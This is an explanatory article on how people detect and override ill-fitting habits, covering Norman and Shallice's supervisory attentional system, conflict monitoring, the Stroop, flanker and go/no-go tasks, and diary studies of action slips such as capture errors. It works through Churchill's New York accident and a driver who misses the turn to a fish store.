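# Supervisory attention and conflict monitoring: how people detect and override a habit that no longer fits

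## What does overriding a habit involve, and how is it measured?

People do most everyday things out of habit and intervene deliberately only occasionally, usually when the habit would give the wrong result. Psychologists study these interventions as part of cognitive control, the processes that bias perception and action toward the current goal, against habit where needed. Two theories of when people intervene have been especially influential. *Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) described a supervisory attentional system, a second level of control that raises or lowers the activation of learned actions as they compete with one another. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposed the theory of conflict monitoring, in which the brain measures how strongly incompatible responses compete and adjusts control accordingly.

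Three weeks after a car hit him in New York, Winston Churchill (1932) wrote in a newspaper that "habit played me a deadly trick". On the night of 13 December 1931 he was looking for a friend's house on Fifth Avenue. He told his taxi driver to stop on the far side from the houses and got out in about the middle of the road. He looked left, as he would have in England, where traffic on the second half of the road comes from that side, but in America it comes from the right. He saw headlights some 200 yards away, judged that he had time, and started to cross. A car coming from the right hit him at 30 to 35 miles an hour.

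He knew he was in New York, and he had just spent an hour in a taxi that drove on the right. He could also turn his head to the right, and did so once the car was upon him. The failure came earlier, when he glanced to the left and, by his own account, noticed nothing to suggest that this was the wrong way to look.

Overriding a habit takes three steps: detecting that the habit does not fit, stopping or weakening it, and replacing it with another response. Each step can fail on its own. For example, a driver who notices a red light late may brake as fast as anyone and still cross the stop line.

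Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, divide the process slightly differently, into detecting a signal, selecting an action and executing it. In their model, noisy evidence builds toward a threshold, first for noticing an item and then for each possible response to it. For example, a person in front of crisps and a carrot eats the carrot if the evidence for that action reaches its threshold first. The model has no separate stage for stopping, because stopping is one of the responses a person can select.

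Stopping a habit and replacing it may also be a single event in the brain. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) gives the example of a visitor to England who habitually looks left before crossing the street but needs to look right. As long as the visitor's brain keeps the knowledge "this is England" active, that activity strengthens the pathway for looking right. Because pathways compete, this extra support can be enough to override the habit of looking left, without a separate mechanism to stop it. If the visitor forgets about being in England, they look left again. After enough crossings, looking right also becomes a habit.

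Miller and Cohen's account of the street corner starts after something in the surroundings has reminded the visitor that they are in England. Churchill had reminders all around him, but none worked at the moment he needed it. Detection is therefore the main subject from here on. Researchers have given it less attention than it deserves. Botvinick and colleagues complained in 2001 that most theories dealt with what control does once it is active and hardly at all with what activates it, and Verbruggen and colleagues still called detection neglected in 2014.

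### What counts as a habit

A habit, or prepotent response, is a well-learned response that a situation triggers by itself unless something stops it. A person can be aware of carrying it out. Norman and Shallice point out that "automatic" covers several things, from walking on flat ground without noticing it to the stroke of a skilled player who is fully aware of hitting the ball but is attending to the opponent. In all these cases, the action runs without deliberate direction.

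Researchers who study learning in animals use "habit" more narrowly, to mean a response that persists after its outcome has lost its value. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat that food until it wants no more. If the rat now presses less, it was pressing to get the food, but if it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

Habits in the strict sense have proved hard to produce in people, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) recount in *The evaluation of devaluation*. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues found that people trained for three days to press a key for a snack kept pressing after they had eaten their fill of it, while people trained for one day pressed less. Three later teams did not find this difference. One of them, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts between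 2011 and 2016 to create habits through extra training. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then used money instead of a snack, and devalued one of the two outcomes by making it mean a loss. Extra training again made no difference among their 107 students, and apparent habits were more common in students who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions. Those students were probably still pursuing a reward they thought was worth having.

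One explanation is that people are too good at overriding their habits. In experiments that force very fast answers, people make trained responses that conflict with their goal, but the same people follow the goal when they have more time to prepare. If this explanation is right, ordinary laboratory tests underestimate habits because cognitive control hides them.

The standard tasks for studying override generally do not reduce the value of an outcome, so they do not test whether a response is a "habit" in the rat experimenter's sense. They show that the response is strong enough to compete with the one the instructions call for. This is a weaker claim, but it is all that the two theories require.

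### Three tasks

The general method is to give people an instruction that conflicts with a strong response and measure how much slower and less accurate they become. The German psychologist Narziss Ach used this method early in the twentieth century. According to *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, he had people practise answering nonsense syllables with a rhyme (*zup*, *tup*) and then answer the same syllables by rearranging the letters (*zup*, *puz*). They were slower and made more errors than with syllables they had not practised.

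The **Stroop task** requires no training to create a habit, because literate adults already have years of practice at reading. On a sample trial, the word BLUE appears in red, and the participant has to name the color by saying "red". This trial is incongruent because the habitual and instructed responses differ. If BLUE appeared in blue, the trial would be congruent. According to the summary of the task in *Is there evidence for cross-domain congruency sequence effect?*, people are typically slower and less accurate on incongruent trials.

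The original experiments, reported in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935), used whole sheets of words and a stopwatch. On average, 100 students took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that spelled other colours, an increase of 74 percent. When 70 other students read the words aloud and ignored the ink, the clashing colours slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per hundred words, a difference that Stroop did not consider reliable. This asymmetry makes the task useful for studying habit, because if any clash between word and ink were enough to slow people down, it should have slowed both groups.

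Stroop also tried to eliminate the interference through practice. Eight days of naming the ink colour cut the naming time by about a third but did not abolish the interference, and it left the students much slower at reading colour words in clashing ink, which had been easy before. The reading habit came back far more easily than the naming habit had developed, with the average reading time falling from 34.8 to 22.0 seconds between one day's test and the next.

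In the **Eriksen flanker task**, the competition comes from neighbouring items. *Reliability Theory for Measurements with Variable Test Length* describes a letter version in which a small arrowhead shows where the target will be, then the row SSHSS flashes for 52 milliseconds. The participant has 700 milliseconds from the start of the flash to press the right-hand button, which is the correct response to the middle H. The S's on either side are assigned to the left-hand button. HHHHH would be the congruent counterpart. Participants learned these assignments only minutes earlier, so the task measures competition from a new response rather than a lifelong habit. Its results apply to old habits only if the two kinds of competition work alike.

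The **go/no-go task** requires participants to withhold a response without replacing it with another. Botvinick and colleagues describe a version by Casey and colleagues in which letters appear one at a time and participants press a button for every letter except X. When an X appears after a run of other letters, they should do nothing. Pressing is prepotent only because X is rare. If half the letters were X's and the pace were slow, participants would have little urge to suppress.

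Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, added an older association to this recent one. Their participants saw coloured traffic lights, with 100 go trials and 20 no-go trials in each phase. People pressed by mistake more often when green meant "don't press" than when red did, and swapping blue and purple made no such difference. In the first experiment, green no-go lights did not produce more mistaken presses than the unfamiliar colours. Ceceli and colleagues suspect that their sample of 50 was too small to show a difference. On those data alone, red may have made stopping easier without green making it harder. In later experiments, showing people a score halfway through did not remove the red-green difference, but a score combined with a cash incentive did.

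Researchers measure performance on these tasks by reaction time and error rate. Reaction time, the interval from stimulus to response, shows how much the competition slows correct responses. Researchers usually subtract the average for congruent trials from the average for incongruent ones, and the difference is called the congruency effect. Error rate shows how often the person gives the strong response instead of the correct one. A study needs both measures because people can make fewer errors by responding more slowly. Successful no-go trials have no reaction time, so the main measure for no-go trials is the proportion on which the person presses.

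Neither number shows which step went wrong. A slow answer may come from late detection, a habit that was hard to weaken, or trouble finding the alternative. Verbruggen and colleagues give an example from the stop-signal task, a relative of go/no-go in which the signal to stop arrives after the signal to go. Researchers, including Verbruggen and colleagues in earlier work, had interpreted the estimated stopping time as the duration of an inhibition process. But this estimate also includes the time people need to notice the stop signal, so a long stopping time does not necessarily mean that a person is poor at inhibition.

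### Two brain areas and one brain potential

Brain recordings can help separate the steps, and two areas are particularly relevant to the two theories. The lateral prefrontal cortex covers the outer side of the frontal lobes, in front of the areas that control movement. It receives visual, auditory and touch information and connects to motor areas, so it is well placed to bias one pathway against another, as Miller and Cohen propose. The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two hemispheres face each other, next to the thick band of fibres that joins them. Botvinick and colleagues propose that conflict monitoring happens there. They also acknowledge that studies had found the ACC active in almost every sort of task, from language to imagery to movement, so activity there is not enough by itself to show what the area is doing.

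Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind local nerve-cell activity by several seconds. It locates activity to within a few millimetres but does not time it precisely. According to *Patterns of brain activity in choice or instructed go and no-go tasks*, fMRI studies of go/no-go tasks most often find extra activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex when people withhold a press, and frequently in a region just in front of the motor areas on the brain's inner surface, but they do not show when each area becomes active.

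Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltage changes from large groups of nerve cells. It tracks these changes millisecond by millisecond but gives only a rough indication of where they arise. Single trials are noisy, so researchers line up many trials on the same event, such as a button press, and average them.

Two laboratories working independently around 1990 used this method to find the error-related negativity (ERN), a brain potential that appears around the time of a mistaken response and peaks about a tenth of a second later. It usually starts as the muscles begin to make the response. In *Classifying Response Correctness across Different Task Sets*, the voltage shortly after the button press was about 10 microvolts more negative for errors than for correct responses, and the gap was wider in a flanker task than in a rotation task. ERN researchers usually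 choose the flanker task, partly because they need so few mistakes from it to measure the ERN reliably. *Narcissism Is Associated With Blunted Error‐Related Brain Activity* cites 6 to 14 errors as enough, and its session of 304 trials was expected to produce about 33. The potential comes from somewhere on the inner side of the frontal lobes. Researchers favour the ACC as the source, although an early analysis of scalp recordings could not exclude the neighbouring supplementary motor cortex.

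### What tells control to step in?

A brain potential that starts as the muscles begin to move comes too late to prevent the mistake it accompanies, so something earlier must trigger a successful override. That trigger is easy to imagine as an observer who sees the trouble coming. Churchill, lying in the road, pictured his mind enthroned in a small chamber, with a keyboard for directing his body and loudspeakers that brought in reports from it.

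This doesn't work as an explanation, because the operator at the keyboard would have to notice that looking left was wrong on Fifth Avenue, and how anyone notices that was the original question. Psychologists call the imaginary operator a homunculus, a little person in the head. Botvinick and colleagues object that earlier theories unintentionally kept one, a controller that "just knows" when to act. Verbruggen and colleagues think the field has since replaced it with many smaller ones, with names like "response inhibition" and no account of how they work.

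A theory of override must explain what triggers control without assuming an inner agent that already knows when control is needed. The trigger must be an event or quantity that a fairly simple mechanism could detect without understanding the situation. Both Norman and Shallice's theory and the conflict-monitoring theory must meet this requirement.

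## How do habits take over everyday actions, and how do people notice?

Most habits that run at the wrong time do far less damage than the one that led Churchill into the road. People pour orange juice into the cereal bowl, or drive straight home when they had planned to stop at a shop. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, uses both as examples of slips, actions that differ from what the person intended. Slips are useful evidence about control because they happen when control is absent or late.

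### Collecting slips

Slips are hard to produce in an experiment because they happen mostly when people are not paying much attention, and an experimenter's presence tends to make people pay attention. In the 1970s the British psychologist James Reason therefore asked volunteers to keep diaries. *Inducing Slips of Action* (Clark, 2007) describes two of these studies. In the first, 35 people noted every time they did something other than what they had intended, along with the date, time and circumstances. They recorded 433 incidents, about 12 each. In the second, 63 people also answered questions about their intentions, their physical and mental state and their surroundings.

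Slips were most frequent during highly practised activities, and many volunteers wrote that they had been acting largely automatically. Reason (1979) called slips "the price of automatization" in the subtitle of *Actions not as planned*. Slips peaked just before noon and between five and seven o'clock, when people were busiest and so had more chances to slip. The peaks therefore do not show that any single action was riskier at those hours.

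Reason sorted the incidents into four types: repeating a step, using the wrong object, inserting an action that did not belong, and leaving out one that did. Apart from the omissions, nearly all the slips looked like normal behaviour that would have been fine in another situation. Someone who puts cream in a guest's black coffee, for example, has done what would be right for a guest who takes cream.

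Jónsdóttir, Adólfsdóttir and colleagues (2007), in *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, repeated the exercise with 189 healthy volunteers, who kept diaries for a week. They recorded an average of 6.4 slips each, just under one a day, though the number varied widely between people (standard deviation 4.9). Those who felt more stressed did not record more slips. The researchers had a clinical purpose, because people who have had a minor head injury or whiplash often complain of absent-mindedness, and a diary can show them that they slip less often than they think.

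The largest of the early collections is in *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981). Donald Norman, co-author of the supervisory attentional system model, examined roughly 1,000 incidents. About 200 came from his own collection, and the rest from sources such as Reason's work, official accident reports and a set of pilot errors. For his own collection, he accepted only slips that someone had written down immediately, if possible with a note of what the person had been thinking and how the slip was discovered.

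Norman gave no percentages because he thought they would mislead. Observers choose what to write down, it is sometimes unclear what counts as an error, and nobody had tried to record every slip. He suggested that researchers would probably have to film long stretches of behaviour and search the tapes to get true frequencies. He also reported the view of Donald MacKay, who studied speech errors, that collections of everyday errors can support reasonable estimates if there is a strong case that the unrecorded errors are missing at random.

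That case is hard to make for diaries, because people cannot record a slip they never noticed. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer watched nine nurses give medication and counted 93 errors. The nurses noticed none of them, so a diary study on the same ward would have found nothing. The researcher estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports. The weekly average of 6.4 slips is therefore best read as a minimum.

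### Norman's three classes

Norman explained slips with a theory of how people carry out learned actions. Its basic unit is the schema, which is stored knowledge that runs a learned action or part of one. Schemas are nested, so to drive home, a person only has to activate the top-level schema, which Norman equated with the intention. That schema activates others for following the route, braking and avoiding obstacles, and each runs at the right moment.

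A schema's trigger conditions are the circumstances that make the moment right for it to run. In the 1981 version of the theory, a schema runs if it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. A very active schema can run even when the match is poor. Norman had to allow inexact matches because a system that required exact ones would not make many of the slips that people make.

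His main illustration is a drive home from the university. He can talk to a passenger or listen to the radio on the way, because the driving needs his attention only at a few critical points. If he wants to go to the fish store instead, the route is almost the same, so he sets up only one new schema, for the turn, which has to run at a particular place along the usual road. If that schema is not active enough when he gets there, he misses the turn, continues on the familiar route and arrives home without any fish.

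The habit could take over without growing stronger if the person forgot the exception for a few seconds at the place where it applied.

Norman sorted slips by the point at which the process goes wrong. Some begin with the intention itself, because the person has misjudged the situation or has specified the action too vaguely. (He left out bad decisions and faulty problem-solving, which he did not count as slips.)

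Other slips come from faulty activation. A schema unrelated to the current action may become active, or one that the action needs may lose its activation too soon. One of Norman's informants stood staring into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there. He had finished the schema for walking to the kitchen but had forgotten on the way why he was going.

In the remaining class, the right schemas are active but run at the wrong time, get mixed together, or do not run at all. For example, a man out running was counting his steps when he saw a woman ahead and decided to say "Good morning". She said it first, and he replied "Thirty-three".

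The classes overlap. Norman does not say where the missed fish store belongs, and it fits two classes, because the schema for the turn failed to run and a better-learned route took over. He thought that most slips have several causes, and that any way of sorting them depends on a theory of how action works.

### Capture errors and similar slips

Capture errors, in which a more practised sequence replaces a similar intended one, are the slips that matter most for the study of habit. Norman's rule for them is "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." In a classic example from 1890, William James described absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and ended up in bed. Dressing for dinner and going to bed both start with undressing. Norman argued that if a habit is strong enough, even a partial match of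 this kind can activate its top-level schema, which can then run.

Recent use seems to matter as well as long practice. One person in Norman's collection, who had been playing a lot of cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King." Most adults have surely counted from ten to eleven more often than from ten to Jack, so practice alone would not explain the slip.

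Reason calls these slips strong habit intrusions. In a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he estimates that they make up about 40 percent of all absent-minded slips. He also describes omissions as the most frequent kind of error. These claims can both be true because the categories overlap. The driver who ended up without fish, for example, left out a turn and followed a habit. Norman's warning about percentages applies to this estimate too, but it is fairly safe to conclude that capture errors are common among the slips that people notice.

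Reason lists several situations in which habits are likely to take over. A new goal may require departing from a routine, or a change in local conditions may require adjusting it. People may also walk into a familiar room, such as the bathroom, with no clear purpose and find themselves cleaning their teeth. In most cases, something else has taken the person's attention at the point where the intended action differs from the habitual one.

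When a habit takes over, the results are sometimes serious. In the summer of 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route that he normally drove in a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. The driver told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus."

Norman distinguished capture errors from three other kinds of slip that can look much the same to an observer. One of these is the data-driven slip, in which something in the surroundings prompts the wrong action. In an example he collected, a man standing in front of a room he had just assigned to a visitor decided to phone the department secretary with the room number, but dialled the room number instead of her telephone number. He knew her number very well because it had been his own for four years. A strong habit would have produced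 the right call, but the number on the door displaced it.

Norman's most prominent example of a data-driven slip is the Stroop task, although the habit of reading also plays a part. In a Stroop experiment, the participant has just heard the instruction and is trying to follow it, so the right and wrong answers are both active. On the drive home, the driver's intention may have faded by the time it is needed, and this difference matters for detecting the slip.

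A mode error is an action that would suit a different situation. Norman named it after text editors that have separate modes for entering text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of recovering it. Reason collected an everyday example from someone who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" into the receiver.

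A description error happens when an intention does not specify the action closely enough. A person who means to put the lid on the sugar bowl puts it on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Another throws a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which is in a different room. The toilet and the basket are similar enough for a loose description to fit both, so the error can happen without any habit of throwing shirts into the toilet.

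One way to tell a capture error from a mode error is to imagine interrupting the person with a question. The driver on the way to the fish store could say where he was going, and the question alone might be enough to make him correct his route. The person typing into the wrong mode would give the wrong answer and would need new information. By this test, Churchill's glance to the left looks like a capture error, because he knew he was in New York. The Welsh bus is harder to classify, because Reason treats it as a habit intrusion, but the driver's own words suggest that he had lost track of what he was driving. Norman had the same trouble with "Come in", which he thought could also be a capture error.

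### Slips in the laboratory

Reason noticed that most of the slips in his diaries happened at decision points, where the next step depends on more than the step just finished. After adding cream to coffee, for example, a person has to know whether the sugar is already in. Reason suggested that people slip at these points because they fail to check quickly what they are doing and how far they have got. On this view, a distraction should cause the most slips when it comes just before the check is due.

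As Clark recounts, Botvinick and Bylsma tested this in 2005 by having 22 students each make 50 cups of instant coffee in an hour. (Botvinick had proposed the theory of conflict monitoring four years earlier.) Four of the students came back for a second session. They added the coffee first, then cream and sugar in an order they had to keep varying. On 80 percent of the cups, the experimenter called out "Freeze!" and held up a card with a subtraction problem about money. Some interruptions came in the middle of a step, just after the student had poured in the cream or sugar. Others came at the end, when the student had finished stirring and was about to decide what to do next.

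The students made no errors at decision points on cups made without interruption. They made such errors on 4.0 percent of cups when interrupted in the middle of a step and on 0.9 percent when interrupted at the end, typically by adding sugar twice or leaving it out. The error rate was higher after mid-step interruptions in 11 of the 13 sessions with any such error. If the errors came from missed checks, interruptions at the end of a step should have caused more of them than interruptions in the middle.

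Botvinick and Bylsma concluded that the students had lost track of what they had already done. A person adding cream doesn't need to know whether the sugar is in until the cream is finished and they must decide what to do next. Botvinick's computer model had predicted that people hold such information most weakly when they have no immediate use for it. A distraction at that moment can erase it, which causes an error later, at the next decision.

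The evidence is thin, with only 23 errors in the experiment. Interruptions in the middle of a step also made students more likely to forget to stir, and forgetting could have confused them about where they were in the task. But the gap remained, at 4.9 percent against 0.5 percent, when Botvinick and Bylsma removed the cups with a stirring error and kept only the sessions in which someone had gone wrong at a decision point. They accept that other tasks might give a different result. These were also not capture errors, because adding sugar twice is not an established habit.

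The explanation nevertheless fits the drive to the fish store well. Both routes follow the same road for most of the journey, so the plan to turn off makes no difference there. If driving works like coffee making, the plan is most easily disrupted on that shared stretch, and a conversation that ended well before the turn could still cause the driver to miss it.

Memory Key's *Even tiny interruptions can double or treble work errors* (2013) summarises a study in which 300 people carried out a fixed series of steps on a computer. Three-second interruptions doubled the rate at which people lost their place in the sequence, and four-second interruptions tripled it.

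Clark's own experiment came closer to a capture error. She taught 30 students a sequence of hand movements, each cued by an arrow. Once they knew the sequence, she changed some of the cues, either by moving the arrow or by making it call for a different movement. The students made many slips, most often when the movement had changed. They seemed unable to drop the movement they had already planned. Clark found that they were not simply trading accuracy for speed. Students who slipped more also did worse on a standard test of withholding a response and reported more lapses of attention in daily life, so the task probably measures something that matters outside the laboratory.

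Responding more slowly may still help. In *'Oops! I can't believe I did that!'*, a later thesis that used the same method, older adults avoided more of the slips than younger adults but took longer over their movements.

### Comparing the action with the intention

People catch many of their slips, sometimes after they have started to move. Norman concluded that some process must monitor behaviour separately from the process that selects and carries out the action. This monitoring process can detect a slip only if it compares what the person expected with what happened, and the two differ.

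Checking an action against an intention is difficult because the two are described in different terms. In Norman's example of the drive home, the driver turns the wheel to the right by moving his right hand down and his left hand up. The intention to drive home includes nothing about hands, so a direct comparison can't show whether this movement is correct. Something would first have to work out what the movement does to the car, where the car will go, and whether home lies in that direction.

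Norman's solution was a separate check at each level of an action. As a person turns a general intention into particular movements, each stage produces a more detailed specification, which a check can compare with what happens at that level. In speech, one check might cover pitch and loudness, another pronunciation, another word choice and another meaning. The low-level checks can be quite simple, but checking meaning is harder because the speaker must understand the sentence as a listener would and then judge whether it expresses the original idea.

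A check at one level can miss an error at another. Norman tells of someone driving a van who saw that the passenger-side mirror was badly adjusted. The driver meant to ask the passenger to fix it, but said "window" instead of "mirror". The confused passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request with the same wrong word. This happened several times, as the passenger tried to work out what was wrong with the window and the driver grew frustrated.

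The driver was monitoring the request and tried to correct it by pronouncing the words more clearly, although "window" had already been clear. Norman suggests that the intention had been too vague, something like "adjust that object on the right side of the van". "Window" fit this description, so checking the word against it would have revealed no error. The window may also have come to mind because the driver was looking through it at the mirror.

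An error in the intention itself is even harder to detect. If a person has misjudged the situation, the action will match the intention at every level, so all the checks will pass. Norman accepted that a system of this kind could not detect such an error. The same difficulty arises on the drive home once the driver has forgotten the fish store. Every movement of the wheel is correct for the route the driver is now following, so the driver may not notice the mistake until they find they have no fish.

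Norman's account partly removes the need for a little person in the head, because a mechanism can compare two signals of the same kind without understanding what the driver is doing. But the mechanism needs a correct expectation to compare with, and the account does not explain what keeps that expectation available when a habit has taken over.

### How people catch their own errors

Abigail Sellen, who worked with Norman, collected nearly 600 everyday errors in a diary study and asked how the people who made them had noticed them. Her *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) covers slips, lapses and mistakes. A lapse is a failure to remember something at the right time, such as forgetting that the coffee is ready. A mistake is a faulty plan that the person carries out as intended.

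In Sellen's 1990 dissertation, 75 people recorded their errors throughout the day and how they detected them. Alexander gives figures from this study. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) gives examples of each way people notice errors.

| How the error came to light | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The result was wrong | In January, a person sees last year's date on a letter | 39.5% |
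| A forgotten intention came back to mind (lapses) | A person suddenly remembers the bread | 26.2% |
| Another person pointed it out | A listener questions a wrong word | 15.6% |
| The action itself felt or looked wrong | A typist feels a wrong keystroke without looking at the screen | 11.2% |
| A physical obstacle stopped the action | The wrong key will not open the door | 7.6% |

Sellen set the lapses aside because remembering a forgotten intention is a different process from noticing a wrong action. People caught only about 15 percent of the remaining errors from the action itself and more than half from its result. This is discouraging for an account of override, because by the time people see the result of an error, it is usually too late to prevent it.

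However, these figures are biased because they include only errors that somebody noticed. They probably also leave out the quickest corrections. Blavier and colleagues cite experiments that recorded the electrical activity of arm muscles while people chose between two responses. People began to contract the muscle for the wrong response but corrected themselves about ten times as often as they made a complete error. They wouldn't record such corrections in a diary, so the true share of errors that people catch from the action itself may be much larger than 11 percent.

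A person who catches a slip from the action may notice that a movement did not go as planned, as the typist does, or that a well-executed action is the wrong one, as when someone who wanted coffee realises that he is making tea. For Sellen, capture errors of this second kind happen because attention has moved elsewhere and the action no longer matches the intention. The person can notice the error only when his attention returns to what he meant to do, and while distracted he has no particular reason to think of that.

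To notice an error from its result, a person must have some expectation about the result, be able to see it, pay enough attention to it, and connect the surprise with something they did. In one slip from Norman's collection, a woman poured orange juice into her coffee mug and drank it without noticing. She discovered the slip only when she wanted coffee and found the remains of the juice.

In laboratory studies, researchers can count the errors that people miss as well as those they catch. Alexander describes an experiment by Allwood in which 16 people thought aloud as they solved two statistics problems. They caught 87 percent of their errors in carrying out a step, but only 52 percent of their errors in choosing a method. In a later study by Rizzo and colleagues, 16 people made 1,277 errors while working with a database and caught 1,097 of them. In one condition they missed 5 percent of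 their slips and lapses but 32 percent of their mistakes on unfamiliar problems. In the other, the rates were nearly equal, at 16 and 18 percent.

People generally catch slips more easily than mistakes, as Norman's account would predict. They can notice a slip by comparing it with what they intended, but a mistake matches the intention, so only its result can reveal it. Alexander found a similar pattern in her study of reports that pilots and others filed with an aviation safety database. Few of the reports concerned slips, apparently because pilots usually corrected them before anything worth reporting happened. Most concerned lapses and mistakes, which usually came to light only when air traffic control intervened.

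Blavier and colleagues describe omissions as harder to detect than any other error, although many occur during routine actions. An omission produces no movement to inspect and often no visible result. Norman adds that if a person forgets both the action and the intention, little remains to alert anyone. A capture error often includes an omission, such as missing the turn toward the fish store, and the habit that replaces the missing step looks normal.

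Even a person who notices a slip in time may fail to stop it. *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) describes someone who planned to lock the door without putting the chain on, but locked it and then put the chain on anyway, thinking all the while that this was not what he or she wanted to do. Reason reports a similar case of a person leaving a library who pulled out a wallet at the turnstile despite knowing that there was nothing to pay. Both people knew that the action did not match their intention, but they lacked a way for that knowledge to weaken the habit before the action was complete.

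## How does the supervisory attentional system override a habit?

The person at the library turnstile pulled out a wallet despite knowing there was nothing to pay. In Norman and Shallice's theory, this can happen because knowing the right action gives a person no direct control over movement. The knowledge can only make the right schema more active or the wrong one less active, and the two schemas then compete. The theory first appeared in a technical report in December 1980 and was published as a book chapter in 1986.

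### How schemas compete

A schema can be dormant, activated or selected. A dormant schema is stored in long-term memory and plays no part in what the person is doing. An activated schema is ready to run and has an activation value. When that value passes the schema's threshold, the schema is selected and controls what the person does, whether that is a movement or a mental operation. Thresholds can differ between schemas. Norman and Shallice suggest that a schema's threshold may fall with use, which would make a practised action easier to trigger.

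Norman and Shallice call an activity's top-level schema its source schema. Activation usually spreads from this schema to others, which then act as source schemas themselves. For example, the schema for driving activates one for overtaking, which activates others for smaller actions such as signalling.

Norman's own version of the theory made a good match with the trigger conditions a separate requirement. In the joint version, a match adds to the schema's activation, and selection depends only on the total. A schema can therefore run when its trigger conditions are absent, or stay unselected when they match perfectly, if other influences are strong enough.

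Motivation is one of these influences, though it works slowly. In a case collected by Reason, a man went to his garage to drive to work and found himself putting on his gardening boots and jacket. Norman and Shallice accept that he may also have wanted to avoid work. That wish and the sight of the boots could together have pushed the gardening schema over its threshold, even if neither was enough alone.

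The competition between schemas is called contention scheduling. It has to keep incompatible actions apart without delaying compatible ones. A skilled typist typing "very" needs the left index finger for both the *v* and the *r*, so those two movements have to happen one at a time. The middle finger can start toward the *e* while the index finger is still moving to the *v*. Norman and Shallice propose that schemas inhibit each other when they need the same finger or the same mental process. This inhibition enlarges any existing difference in activation, so two incompatible schemas are unlikely to pass their thresholds together. They left open how strongly any two schemas inhibit each other.

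Once selected, a schema keeps running even if its activation falls. It stops when it reaches its goal, when something actively switches it off, or when it lacks something it needs, perhaps because a more active schema is using it. Stopping a movement therefore means selecting another schema, one that uses the muscles that brake the limb. Norman and Shallice argue that this is as hard as starting a movement, unless something external stops the limb. They cite experiments in which people responded to a signal more slowly when it came at the start or end of a movement than when it came in between.

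This would explain what happened at the turnstile. If the hand was already moving toward the wallet, lowering the activation of the paying schema would have come too late.

### Why supervision only adds a bias

The supervisory attentional system can influence action only by changing the activation of schemas. Norman and Shallice write that "No direct attentional control of selection is required (or allowed)." A schema's activation returns to its normal value when supervision stops.

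They imposed this restriction partly because they wanted a single quantity, activation, to represent every kind of priority, so that a wish, a habit and a deliberate intention could be weighed against one another. They were also answering the psychologist Alan Allport, who had criticised theories of attention for relying on an all-purpose central processor through which everything had to pass. In their theory, most actions bypass the supervisor, so its limited capacity matters only when an action needs its help.

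If attention can only bias the competition, a strong enough trigger should also sometimes win against an action the person is deliberately attending to. Norman and Shallice explain the Stroop effect this way, as well as why a person's own name tends to interrupt another task. They also cite a 1978 experiment by McLean and Shulman, who directed people's attention to a possible signal and then distracted them. Some bias toward the signal remained, which Norman and Shallice thought was a better fit for a system that biases processing than for one that selects it. This evidence isn't decisive, because a system that selected actions directly but sometimes made mistakes could also produce intrusions.

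Supervision is slow and handles one thing at a time. It also masks some of the activation that comes from the surroundings, so a practised action becomes less smooth when a person deliberately controls it. A new skill is especially demanding because it consists of many small schemas, and the supervisory system must boost each one separately.

Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that seem to need supervision:

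- planning or making a decision
- troubleshooting, when something goes wrong in an action already under way
- carrying out a new or poorly learned sequence
- doing something that the person judges to be dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

The list is based mainly on how such tasks feel to the people doing them. In all five, contention scheduling alone would probably produce an error.

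To overcome a habit, the supervisor has to strongly activate the appropriate schema, inhibit the habitual one, or both, and it has to keep doing so. Norman and Shallice describe how one of them had decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert, but after "only a brief lapse of attention, the cake got eaten." They define will as this output of the supervisor, so will comes in degrees. Raising an arm takes almost no will, while getting out of bed takes none on some mornings and a great deal on others.

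### The fish store in numbers

Norman and Shallice gave no equations, but invented numbers can show how their theory applies to the driver who meant to stop at the fish store. Two schemas compete at the junction, a habitual one for staying on the usual road and one for turning off. Suppose the familiar road gives the habit 0.7 units of activation, while the sight of the junction gives the turn 0.4 and supervision adds another 0.5. Each schema then loses an amount equal to half of the other's activation, and a schema takes control if it still has more than 0.4.

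| Situation | Usual road, before and after inhibition | Turn, before and after inhibition | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the junction, full supervision | 0.70 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.15 | Stays on the road |
| At the junction, full supervision | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.90 → 0.55 | Turns off |
| At the junction, weak supervision (0.1) | 0.70 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.15 | Stays on the road |
| At the junction, no supervision | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.40 → 0.05 | Stays on the road |

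Even full supervision does not start the turn before the junction, because the turn still lacks its trigger. The driver can therefore keep the fish store in mind for miles without turning early.

Whether the driver overrides the habit depends on how much supervisory attention is present at the junction. A driver who thinks hard about the fish store until just before the turn, but is then distracted by a joke, drives home. The same happens if the driver is still thinking about the store at the turn, but too weakly to override the habit.

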